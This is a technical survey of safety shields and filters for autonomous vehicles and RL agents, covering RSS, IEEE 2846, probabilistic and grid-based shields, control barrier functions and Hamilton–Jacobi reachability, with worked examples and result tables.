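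In heavy traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obeys the strictest one. This avoids the rapid growth in the number of states that makes grid-based shields for several vehicles hard to compute.

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) recommends adding RSS to a complex driving system as a separate layer. The system drives normally until the gap is about to become unsafe, when a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. This layer is a post-shield that uses the safe-distance condition instead of the winning region.

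The 27.8 metres depend heavily on the assumed numbers. The next table changes one of them at a time:

| Changed assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 30.7 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 41.9 m |
| The response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 42.9 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 16.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4 | 61.9 m |

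Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in choosing these numbers. A high value of B covers more of what front cars might do but makes the rear car keep distances that disrupt traffic. They want regulators to set the values.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions about how other road users may behave. Developers can use it with RSS or any other safety model. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

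The standard describes common situations, such as following another vehicle, meeting oncoming traffic or passing a parked bus that might hide a pedestrian. For each, it lists the quantities a safety model must put a limit on. When a car follows another vehicle, for example, the model must assume a maximum for how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Foreseeable behaviour includes breaking the law, so a model must account for pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore a stop sign.

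The standard names the limits but does not give their values. When IEEE prepared the overview, it knew of only two such assumptions in regulations. The United Nations rules on automated lane keeping classify braking by the automated car at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules allow the assumption that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

Measurements don't determine the values either. IEEE's literature review found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for pedestrians at intersections, but the maximum was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in another. The higher figure is about the top recorded speed of the fastest sprinter. A pedestrian five metres from a car's path would reach it in 3.3 seconds at 1.5 m/s and in 0.4 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A car that always allowed for pedestrians moving at 12.4 m/s could hardly drive past a pavement.

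A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), gives guidance on choosing the values, checking them and updating them as a situation develops. Well-chosen values address only part of the problem, because the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

### Criticisms of RSS

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the distance formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but they can collide before then.

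Suppose both cars again travel at 15 m/s, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car needs less room to stop. But the front car slows down while the rear car is still responding. The gap shrinks by 2.4 metres before their speeds are equal, so the cars collide if they start closer together than that.

The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues give an extended formula that covers it.

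A bigger problem is that the true braking rates are unknown. They depend on tyres, brake temperature, slope and ice, and one car may be on cleared tarmac while the other is on snow. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s for various combinations of braking ability. It was 40.5 metres when both could brake well, but 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car had excellent grip. A car that always allowed for the worst case would have to stay more than 700 metres behind the car ahead, even on a dry summer road.

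They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The car then estimates which set it is in and keeps the matching distance. This makes driving practical again, but the proof holds only if the car has chosen the right set, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the research and employed Weast, so the criticism comes from people close to RSS.

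RSS also needs a separate rule and proof for each kind of driving situation, and there are many. Hasuo argues that a shield can use the rules that exist and rely on the driving system alone in other situations. This is reasonable engineering, but the guarantee does not cover the whole journey.

Hasuo also pointed out that the existing proofs were done by hand and could contain mistakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses this for straight-line driving with a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that RSS prevents collisions.

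Cautious cars could also hold up traffic. One of the original aims of RSS was to avoid overly defensive driving, and *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up from Mobileye, repeats that aim. The paper also extends RSS to a braking system for human drivers, with a guarantee that holds when everyone complies. Hasuo mentions that letting the car swerve as well as brake also reduces the caution, because the car then needs less distance.

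According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), RSS can also assign responsibility wrongly when a driver departs from the proper response in a way that turns out to help others. For example, a driver might accelerate out of the path of a skidding lorry instead of braking. The fifth rule seems to permit this, but that rule is harder to write as a formula than a following distance is.

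Researchers still use RSS to judge who caused a collision, though not always as the main standard. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a simulated collision counts against the automated car if a reference driver in its place would have avoided it. The main reference driver is a model that brakes gradually as danger increases, which is closer to how people drive than a switch between safe and unsafe. RSS is an additional check.

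### Keeping risk below a bound

A requirement can also limit the probability of collisions rather than forbid them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousand times lower than the rate they give for human drivers. Such a bound applies to everything the car does in an hour, whereas a shield checks one action at a time.

Suppose a car passes a series of junctions. At each one it can wait for a clear road, which carries no risk, or pull into a gap with a 1% chance of a crash. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 1% allows the car to take the gap at every junction. A car that does so has a 9.6% chance of crashing within 10 junctions and a 63% chance within 100. Making the shield look further ahead doesn't help, because its risk calculation assumes that the car will act as safely as possible afterwards, which here means waiting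 at every later junction.

One remedy is to divide the permitted risk equally among all decisions. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so with the target of one in a billion, each decision could add a risk of about 3 in 100 trillion, and the total would stay within the bound. But the shield would block any decision whose risk exceeded its share, even if all the others carried no risk.

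A shield could use the allowance better by tracking how much risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues give an example with three successive risks of 10%, where the agent can avoid the first two but not the third. Taking one avoidable risk brings the total to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%. With a bound of 20%, the agent can therefore take the second risk only if it avoided the first. The shield of Jansen and colleagues does not track past risk. With δ = 0.5, it permits both, because each choice by itself less than doubles the smallest achievable risk.

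A classical, zero-risk shield guarantees that every agent stays safe and that the shield never interferes with an agent that is already safe. Once some risk is permitted, even a shield with perfect memory can't always guarantee both.

Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model, which we can picture as a building. A robot enters the left or the right room with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain failure, and the permitted risk of failure is 50%. A robot that would take the bad door in only one room is safe by this standard, whichever room that is, but a robot that would take it in both rooms always fails.

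Suppose the robot is in the left room and chooses the bad door. The shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the choice, it may interfere with a safe robot. If it allows the choice, it must block the bad door in the right room, which interferes with a robot that takes the bad door only there.

Heck and colleagues offer several shields that give up part of one guarantee:

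- The optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever it didn't go. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it may let an unsafe one exceed the bound. In the building, it allows both bad doors.
- The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the places the agent didn't go. It always keeps to the bound, but in the experiments it allowed little more than a classical shield.
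- A saturated shield keeps to the bound and allows so much that it could not allow any further behaviour without breaking it. One example permits the bad door in the left room only. Such shields always exist, but there are usually many of them, and each favours different agents.

No algorithm is known for computing a saturated shield in general, so Heck and colleagues build an approximation step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a record of choices the agent has made. They add each choice to the allowed set only if the worst agent the enlarged set permits would still stay within the bound.

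This can happen before deployment (offline) or while the agent operates (online). The online shield has to wait until a run ends before it allows anything new. If it updated immediately, it could allow the bad door in whichever room the robot entered, and a robot that takes both would always fail.

The table shows the results for a drone delivery task with a permitted risk of 20%. The drone's policy pursues rewards without regard for safety.

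| Shield | Risk of failure | Share of the drone's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built offline, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The limit on individual actions had no effect here, while the online and offline shields kept to the bound and allowed far more than the classical shield. They still interfered with some agents that didn't need a shield. In a power-management task, an agent that acted at random had a 13.1% risk of failure, below the permitted 20%, but the online shield blocked about 17% of its choices.

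The online shield was fast enough, handling at least 700 queries a second. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. But the largest model had about 87,000 states, and the method requires the exact probability of every transition, which is not available for a street.

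## Turning continuous motion into a finite model

The most direct way to turn continuous motion into a finite safety game is discretisation, which divides the state space into cells. One cell might contain every state in which a cart is 10 to 11 metres from a wall and moving at 3 to 4 m/s.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, follow the usual procedure:

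1. Cut the state space into cells and choose a finite list of actions.
2. For each cell and action, find all the cells the system could be in one time step later.
3. Solve the safety game on the cells, letting the surroundings pick among the possible next ones.
4. During operation, look up the cell that contains the present state and allow only the actions that the solution lists for it.

The result is sound if step 2 includes every cell that any state in the starting cell could reach under any disturbance, and if a cell counts as safe only when all of it is safe. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a shield with these properties also keeps the continuous system safe.

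A car may have a safe strategy even when the grid model has none, because the grid can be too coarse to capture it. Corsi and colleagues point out that some safe strategies will always be missed, since no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind. Their shield is as permissive as the grid allows, but it can still be much stricter than safety requires.

### A brake that never works

The cart rolling towards a wall shows how much a grid can distort motion. Suppose the cart brakes at 5 m/s² and the shield decides every 0.1 seconds, so each braking step lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s. If the speed cells are 1 m/s wide, a cart in the cell from 3 to 4 m/s ends up at 2.5 to 3.5 m/s and may still be in the same cell. Since the game tracks only the cell, the opponent can choose this outcome at every step, and in the game the brake never slows the cart. Even a parked cart counts as unsafe, because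 it shares a cell with carts that are still creeping forward. The backward computation marks every cell as dangerous, although a real cart would stop.

Speed cells of 0.5 m/s, plus a separate cell for a cart at rest, solve this problem because each braking step now takes the cart to a lower speed cell. The distance cells cause a similar problem. A cart travelling at just under 3.5 m/s needs seven braking steps and 1.2 metres to stop. With distance cells 1 metre wide, the opponent can move the cart one cell closer to the wall in each of those steps, so the shield makes it brake 8 metres from the wall. Cells of 10 centimetres reduce this to 1.7 metres, but the grid then has ten times as many distance cells.

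Control engineers use "spurious trajectories" to mean movements that are possible on the grid but not in reality. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) describes how they multiply as the number of steps grows. In its example, a system that starts in one cell could be in either of two cells after one step and in any of 12 after two. To address this, the paper lets the length of the time step vary, which gave better controllers than a fixed step.

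A model that checks safety only at each time step can also miss unsafe states between steps, as with the drones that collided while swapping cells. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, far enough to drive through a bollard between two checks, so a sound model has to include the states in between.

### How many cells a car needs

A grid covering 100 by 100 metres, with half-metre position cells, 72 headings and 20 speeds, has 200 × 200 × 72 × 20 = 57.6 million cells. This is within the billions of states that current methods can handle. Adding one pedestrian, with the same position resolution and no speed or heading, multiplies the number of cells by 40,000, to 2.3 trillion. A table with one byte per cell would then take up 2.3 terabytes.

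Four variables is also a small number for a car model. *AMYTISS* (2020) presents software that computes controllers on parallel hardware. It includes a model of a BMW 320i with seven variables and parameters for the car's mass, tyre stiffness and centre of gravity.

The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), a comparison of verification tools, includes a seven-variable car model for which a plain grid gave no useful guarantee. The grid had 157,500 cells but only six intervals for each position coordinate, so the position cells were 4 metres wide. No cell fitted entirely inside the target area, so the guaranteed probability of reaching it was zero. Building the model took 5.2 hours and solving it took another 25 hours.

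Grids work better when a few variables describe the whole situation. Designers have used grids for aircraft collision avoidance and for a simplified car in the CARLA simulator.

### Sampling is faster but loses the proof

Finding every cell that an action can lead to takes the most computation. Set-based methods calculate an over-approximation of everything reachable from a cell, which preserves the proof. Sampling simulates the motion from a few points in the cell and records where they end up. It can miss a cell that is reachable only from points in between. The opponent in the game then lacks a move that the real surroundings have, so a shield that looks safe in the game can still allow a crash.

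Brorholt and colleagues compared the two on a bouncing ball. A player must keep the ball bouncing forever, deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. A hit drives the ball downwards but works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up, and each bounce reduces its speed by 3% to 15%. An agent trained without a shield, but with a penalty for letting the ball stop bouncing, did not learn a safe strategy.

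The ball has only two variables, height and velocity, but the grids had 0.9 million or 3.6 million cells. The sampling method placed evenly spaced points in each cell and simulated the ball from each one. The set-based calculations used the program JuliaReach, which divides each 0.1-second period into smaller time steps. Brorholt and colleagues tested the shields on an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and never need the shield to intervene.

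| Method | Cells | Setting | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.9 million | 4 points per cell | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.9 million | 16 points per cell | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run in a million |
| Sampling | 3.6 million | 16 points per cell | 19 min | No unsafe run in a million |
| Set-based | 3.6 million | Time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state looks unsafe |
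| Set-based | 3.6 million | Time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Proof of safety |

Sampling with too few points missed dangerous moves and allowed an unsafe run. The set-based method had the opposite problem when its time step was too coarse. It included so many impossible moves that it found no safe strategy from the starting state. It also found none on the smaller grid, where sampling with 16 points produced a shield that passed every test.

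Set-based shields take far longer to compute, even for the ball, which is a favourable case because it obeys linear equations between bounces. If each cell took as long as it does for the ball, the car's 57.6 million cells would take about 27 days. Adding the pedestrian would raise this to 3,000 years, or 23 years with sampling. These figures are rough, and each cell would probably take longer for a car because it has more variables and actions.

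Sampling is fast, but it provides only statistical evidence. In a separate test of 100 million random moves, three points per dimension were enough to predict over 99% of the outcomes, but a proof must cover all of them. In the same study, sampling two points per dimension on a coarse grid produced a shield for a voltage converter that passed its tests. Three or four points made the starting state look unsafe, so the first shield existed only because sampling had missed some of the transitions.

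*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) starts from recorded moves but surrounds each outcome with an over-approximation of where nearby states could have gone. For a car-parking task, the method took 72 minutes to build a model of 144 cells that is correct with a probability of at least 95%. It had to divide each cell into nine parts, because the over-approximations were otherwise so large that the guarantee became meaningless.

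### Following another car

Brorholt and colleagues also tested sampling on cruise control, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Either car can accelerate, slow down or hold its speed at any time. Earlier researchers had designed safety strategies for this task by hand, while the grid method needed only a simulation model.

A grid of 190,000 cells was too coarse and made the starting state look unsafe. With 1.5 million cells, the computation took 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of points. No test run ended in a crash, which gave 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. The shield also handles a front car that reverses. If the controlled car is standing still and the front car is reversing towards it at speed, the shield only allows the controlled car to reverse too.

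The same experiments compared a pre-shield with a post-shield. In the table, a lower cost is better.

| How the shield was used | Average cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Post-shield, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.6 |
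| Pre-shield | 6,912 | – |

The pre-shield reduced the cost by 39%, because the agent had learned to drive within the shield's limits. The post-shielded agent had learned a strategy that relied partly on unsafe actions, which the shield kept replacing. Choosing better replacements, the problem Jin and colleagues worked on, reduced the cost by at most 5% here.

### What a failed grid looks like

The most obvious sign of failure is that the starting state has no safe action. A less obvious sign is a shield that works but blocks nearly every action, like the one that stopped the cart 8 metres from the wall.

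Neither sign shows whether the grid is too coarse or the task is impossible. A designer can try smaller cells, but if that fails too, the same doubt remains. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) addresses this for monotone systems, in which raising a starting value never lowers a later one, by computing two finite models. The pessimistic model yields a usable controller, and the optimistic model yields a region that contains every state from which safety is possible. The true safe region lies between the pessimistic and optimistic regions, so the gap between them shows how much the grid may have excluded. For a vehicle with two variables and a grid of 280 × 60 cells, the pessimistic region was almost the same as the true one.

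### Coordinates that fit the motion

Cells of the wrong shape can make safe states count as unsafe. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object that circles a round obstacle. Since its distance from the centre never changes, an object that starts outside the obstacle stays outside. But a square cell near the obstacle also contains points on smaller circles that do hit it. The whole cell therefore counts as unsafe, then so do the cells that lead to it, and on a grid with cells of width 1 the entire map ends up counting as unsafe.

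Describing the object by its angle and distance from the centre solves this. Each cell is then a piece of a ring, and the object never leaves its ring. No cell outside the obstacle leads into it, so the same computation ends immediately with the correct answer.

For the bouncing ball, the corresponding quantity is mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. Replacing height with energy reduced the grid by a factor of 800.

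| Model | Cells in original coordinates | Cells in new coordinates | Original computing time | New computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The choice of coordinates matters. Energy and velocity work for the ball, but energy and height make every cell look unsafe. Energy depends on the square of the velocity, so energy and height don't show whether the ball is rising or falling.

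The researchers knew of no constant quantity for the balancing pole. They ran three passes of the backward computation on a grid too coarse to give a shield, fitted a curve to the resulting boundary, and measured the pole's rotation speed relative to that curve. This suggests that designers can find useful coordinates without physical insight, though the saving was much smaller.

The cart also has a convenient coordinate, the distance that would remain to the wall after braking to a stop. This distance stays constant under full braking, so the opponent can no longer push the cart forward one cell at a time. With 1-metre cells in this coordinate, a cart at 3.5 m/s would not have to brake until it was within 2.2 metres of the wall, instead of 8.

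The proof still holds after a transformation if the transitions are complete, but these three shields again relied on sampling. The researchers also chose the grid sizes by eye so that the old and new shields would look similar, and neither is strictly more permissive than the other. Even so, agents performed slightly better under the transformed shields. It is less clear which coordinates would suit a car in traffic, because other road users' decisions can change almost any quantity that would otherwise stay constant.

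### Storing the shield as a decision tree

A finished shield can be too large for a small on-board computer. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents software that computes a shield by sampling and then compresses it. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the program merges them into larger rectangular regions. It extends a region in one direction at a time, as long as all the cells inside allow the same actions and the region doesn't overlap a finished one. A decision tree then finds the right region through a series of tests, such as whether the height is below 4 metres.

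| Model | Cells | Regions after merging | Time to compute the shield | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, so merging does not reduce safety. Merging saves memory but not computation, since the program must first solve the full grid. Combining it with the energy coordinates saves both. For the ball, the grid then had 1,300 cells and took five seconds to solve, and merging left 79 regions.

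A grid also needs upper limits, and the designer must decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. If it does, the shield lets a fast ball leave the grid, and the game doesn't model what happens next. Treating it as unsafe makes the shield forbid hitting a ball that is already moving fast. The designer of a car's shield would face the same choice at the edge of the car's 100-metre square. Designers can also leave variables out of the grid to save cells, but Brorholt and colleagues warn that a poor choice can make the shield unsound.

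None of the shields in the table failed in 10,000 test runs. That gives 99% confidence that at least 99.47% of runs are safe, so the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 190. The million-run tests of 2023 gave much stronger evidence.

### Small cells only where they matter

A car in the middle of an empty car park can be controlled safely without measuring its position to within half a metre. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) uses several layers of grids with different cell sizes. Coarse cells cover almost all of the safe region, and fine cells appear only around obstacles and at the region's boundary, where control has to be precise. The algorithm has to allow transitions between cells of different sizes, because a cluster of large cells may be safe only if the system can move from it into small ones.

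Other methods start with a coarse grid and split cells only where needed. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) tests this on a mathematical system with two variables. With 400 initial cells, the model was accurate enough without any splitting. With 300, the algorithm had to split some cells and ended with 358. It recalculated only the split cells and those that depended on them, which saved much of the computing time.

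These savings are greatest when danger is confined to a small part of the state space. In dense traffic, a car is close to something most of the time, so fine cells might be necessary almost everywhere.

### A small grid that moves with the robot

The grid can cover only what the robot can see, rather than a whole map. Corsi and colleagues place it around a simulated robot that discovers stationary obstacles as it drives. The robot's state is its two position coordinates and its heading, and small disturbances affect all three. Unlike the sampled shields, theirs include every possible transition, so their guarantee is proven.

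Obstacles can form any pattern, and a visible area of 20 × 20 position cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to compute a shield for each. Corsi and colleagues therefore compute one shield per cell, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program combines the corresponding shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave a state with no actions, for example when an obstacle on the left allows only a right turn and one on the right allows only a left turn. The program removes such states, then repeatedly removes any others that can no longer avoid the removed ones, until every remaining state has a safe action.

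The shield also treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, because the robot can't sense what is there. After each move, the program tries to compute a shield for the new view. If that shield has no safe action for the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old shield, which remains valid because the obstacles don't move.

Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. Combining them was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at every step, but still took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. The robot in the model makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the method is not yet fast enough for it. The robot never crashed, but it sometimes got stuck. With moving obstacles, the old shield would no longer be valid, and Corsi and colleagues leave that case to future work.

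### Dividing the problem among agents

A designer shielding several vehicles can avoid building one grid that covers them all by giving each vehicle's shield a smaller problem. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) demonstrates this with a platoon, or line of cars. Each car chooses an acceleration once a second and sees only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The gap must stay above zero and below 200 metres.

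Computing a shield for each car separately can't guarantee safety. A car can't stop the one behind from running into it, and after such a crash it can't control its distance to the car in front. The solution is to compute each shield under the assumption that the car behind will keep its distance. That car's own shield makes the assumption true, so the guarantees form a chain from the back of the platoon to the front. RSS similarly makes the rear car responsible for keeping the gap.

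For three cars, two of them with controllers, and a maximum gap of 200 metres, the computation of a joint shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the researchers reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and separate local shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and because all the cars are alike, the researchers could use copies of it in a platoon of ten.

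The shielded platoon had no crashes, but its best cost, which measures the gaps between cars, was 26,435. The best unshielded agents achieved 16,854 by driving very close together, which risked a crash. A shielded platoon that picked allowed actions at random had a cost of 71,871.

The division relies on every following car having a working shield, which is reasonable to assume for a platoon under common control but not for ordinary traffic. The designers also had to find suitable guarantees by hand and order them so that no two cars relied on each other.

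Dividing the problem can also make a shield too strict. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose between two actions, and only one combination is unsafe. A similar case would be two robots at a narrow door, where each can go or wait and the only danger is that both go. A joint shield would allow the other three combinations. But if each robot may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both must wait forever.

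The first robot can go if the second robot's shield guarantees that the second will wait. Adalat and colleagues check a whole set of such guarantees at once, so agents can rely on one another without a fixed order. During training, the agents choose among the sets that passed the check and learn which one brings the most reward. The method makes coordination less restrictive, but it requires a finite model that is exact for the shield's purposes, so the designer must still build a sound grid.

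## Computing a shield directly in continuous space

For the cart and the wall, the backward computation only reproduced the braking-distance rule. A shield can check that rule directly at any position and speed, without dividing positions and speeds into cells. It can also make finer corrections, because it doesn't have to choose from a short list of actions. If the agent accelerates slightly too hard, the shield can reduce the acceleration slightly. Control engineers call this kind of post-shield a safety filter.

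Most situations don't come with such a simple rule. Researchers have several ways to find one, which differ in how much a computer can do.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function assigns each state a number h, which is non-negative on a chosen safe set. A safety filter limits how fast h can fall so that h never drops below zero.

Suppose a car is at distance d from a stationary obstacle, travels at speed v and can brake at up to b. Full braking takes v²/2b metres, so the distance that would be left after an emergency stop is

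h = d − v²/(2b).

This is the coordinate that made the cart's grid less wasteful. As the car drives, d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate a, the car's acceleration. Therefore

dh/dt = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b).

Under full braking, a = −b and h stays constant. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number chosen by the designer. This lets h fall quickly while it is large, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. Combining the two formulas and solving for a gives the limit on acceleration:

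a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With d = 30 m, v = 15 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the car needs 18.75 m to stop, so h is 11.25 m and the limit is −1.5 m/s². The car must start braking gently even though it still has room to spare. When h reaches 0, the limit is −6 m/s², which is full braking.

| Distance at 15 m/s | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | +2.5 m/s² | +11.0 m/s² |
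| 30 m | −1.5 m/s² | +3.0 m/s² |
| 25 m | −3.5 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the agent's. If it controls only acceleration and the agent's command exceeds the limit, the filter applies the limit instead. If it also controls steering, each safety requirement rules out everything on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible commands, and the filter picks the nearest remaining point. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. The boundaries are straight only if the commands enter the equations of motion linearly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control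 by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) adds such a filter to a controller that stabilises traffic but is not necessarily safe by itself.

The proof requires that every safe state has an available command that satisfies the inequality. In the example, full braking always satisfies it. But if the designer assumed b = 8 m/s² for a car that can brake at only 6 m/s², the filter would treat 14.1 metres as enough room to stop from 15 m/s. The car would hit the obstacle at 7.5 m/s even under full braking.

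The simpler choice h = d fails for another reason. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter can't satisfy the inequality by adjusting the acceleration. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers extensions of the theory to such cases and to limited actuators.

Requirements can also conflict, even when each barrier function is valid by itself. If the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the car in front, but no harder than 3 m/s² to avoid being hit from behind, the quadratic program has no solution.

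Another problem is that the proof assumes continuous corrections, while a real filter updates its command at intervals. With α = 1 and an update every 0.1 seconds, the gaps between updates do no harm in the example, because h falls by at most a tenth of its value per interval while the car brakes. With α = 20, a car with half a metre to spare at 15 m/s would brake at only 2 m/s² until the next update, and by then it would be half a metre short of the distance it needs to stop.

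*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the condition that avoids this by limiting how much h may fall from one update to the next. The resulting optimisation problem remains easy to solve when the motion is linear and h has a suitable shape, but may otherwise be harder than a quadratic program.

A filter can also keep a robot safe but leave it stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. If a robot's goal is behind a long wall, the filter removes the part of its motion that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stays there.

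The main difficulty is finding h. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in their survey, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that this is not trivial, especially when obstacles move. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds h from a safe set that other software must compute first, and tests the result on hardware. The designer can tune how early the filter intervenes.

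### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For the car and the wall, we knew that full braking was the best response to danger. The best response is less obvious if the car can also swerve and there is a crosswind, but we can compute it with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

The method solves a safety game in continuous time, in which the opponent picks disturbances, such as gusts, within known limits. The value function V(x) is the smallest distance the car ever has to an obstacle if it starts in state x and both sides play optimally. If V is positive, the car can stay clear of obstacles forever; otherwise, the opponent can force a collision. For the car and the wall, V equals h, because the smallest distance under full braking is the distance left when the car stops.

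A computer finds V by solving a differential equation backwards in time from the unsafe states, similar to the backward computation in a grid world. Schoellig and colleagues point out that this method yields approximately the largest possible safe set, while a barrier function generally covers only part of that set.

The drawback is that the computer usually solves the equation on a grid of points. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) computed V for a simulated robot in an enclosure of 2 by 5.6 metres. The robot's state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading, but a grid spaced at 2 centimetres and 2 degrees had 5.1 million points. Adding one pedestrian's position at the same resolution would raise this to 146 billion. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the method becomes infeasible beyond about four state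 variables.

Researchers have tried to get around this limit by training neural networks to approximate V, but the trained network may not be trustworthy. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) presents a learned filter designed to be verifiable after training.

Once V is available, using it takes little computation. A common design lets the agent choose any command while V is positive and switches to the best safe command when V reaches zero. This interferes as little as possible, but it relies on switching at exactly the right moment. Suppose the car from the example has 10 centimetres to spare and accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next update 0.1 seconds later. It then needs 2.2 metres more than it has to stop, and will hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s despite full braking.

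Borquez measured this effect using a controller that ignored obstacles, so avoiding collisions depended entirely on the filter. The remedy was to switch earlier, as soon as the worst possible command and disturbance could bring the robot into an unsafe state before the next update. Each setting was tested in 100 runs, and the overlap is the median among runs that ended in a collision.

| Time between updates | Safe runs, original filter | Safe runs, earlier switch | Deepest overlap with obstacle, original | Deepest overlap, earlier switch |
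|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

The original filter failed in about nine runs out of ten, even though the robot moved at only 0.3 m/s and the filter had an exact model and exact state information. The earlier switch helped greatly, but there were still 14 to 33 collisions per 100 runs.

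The paper includes a proof that the earlier switch guarantees safety, which these collisions contradict. The proof assumes the safe controller can always keep the robot out of danger once it takes over. But that controller also updates only at intervals, while V is computed as if it could react continuously. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to this mismatch. Numerical error may also have contributed, because the typical overlap was smaller than the grid's 2-centimetre spacing.

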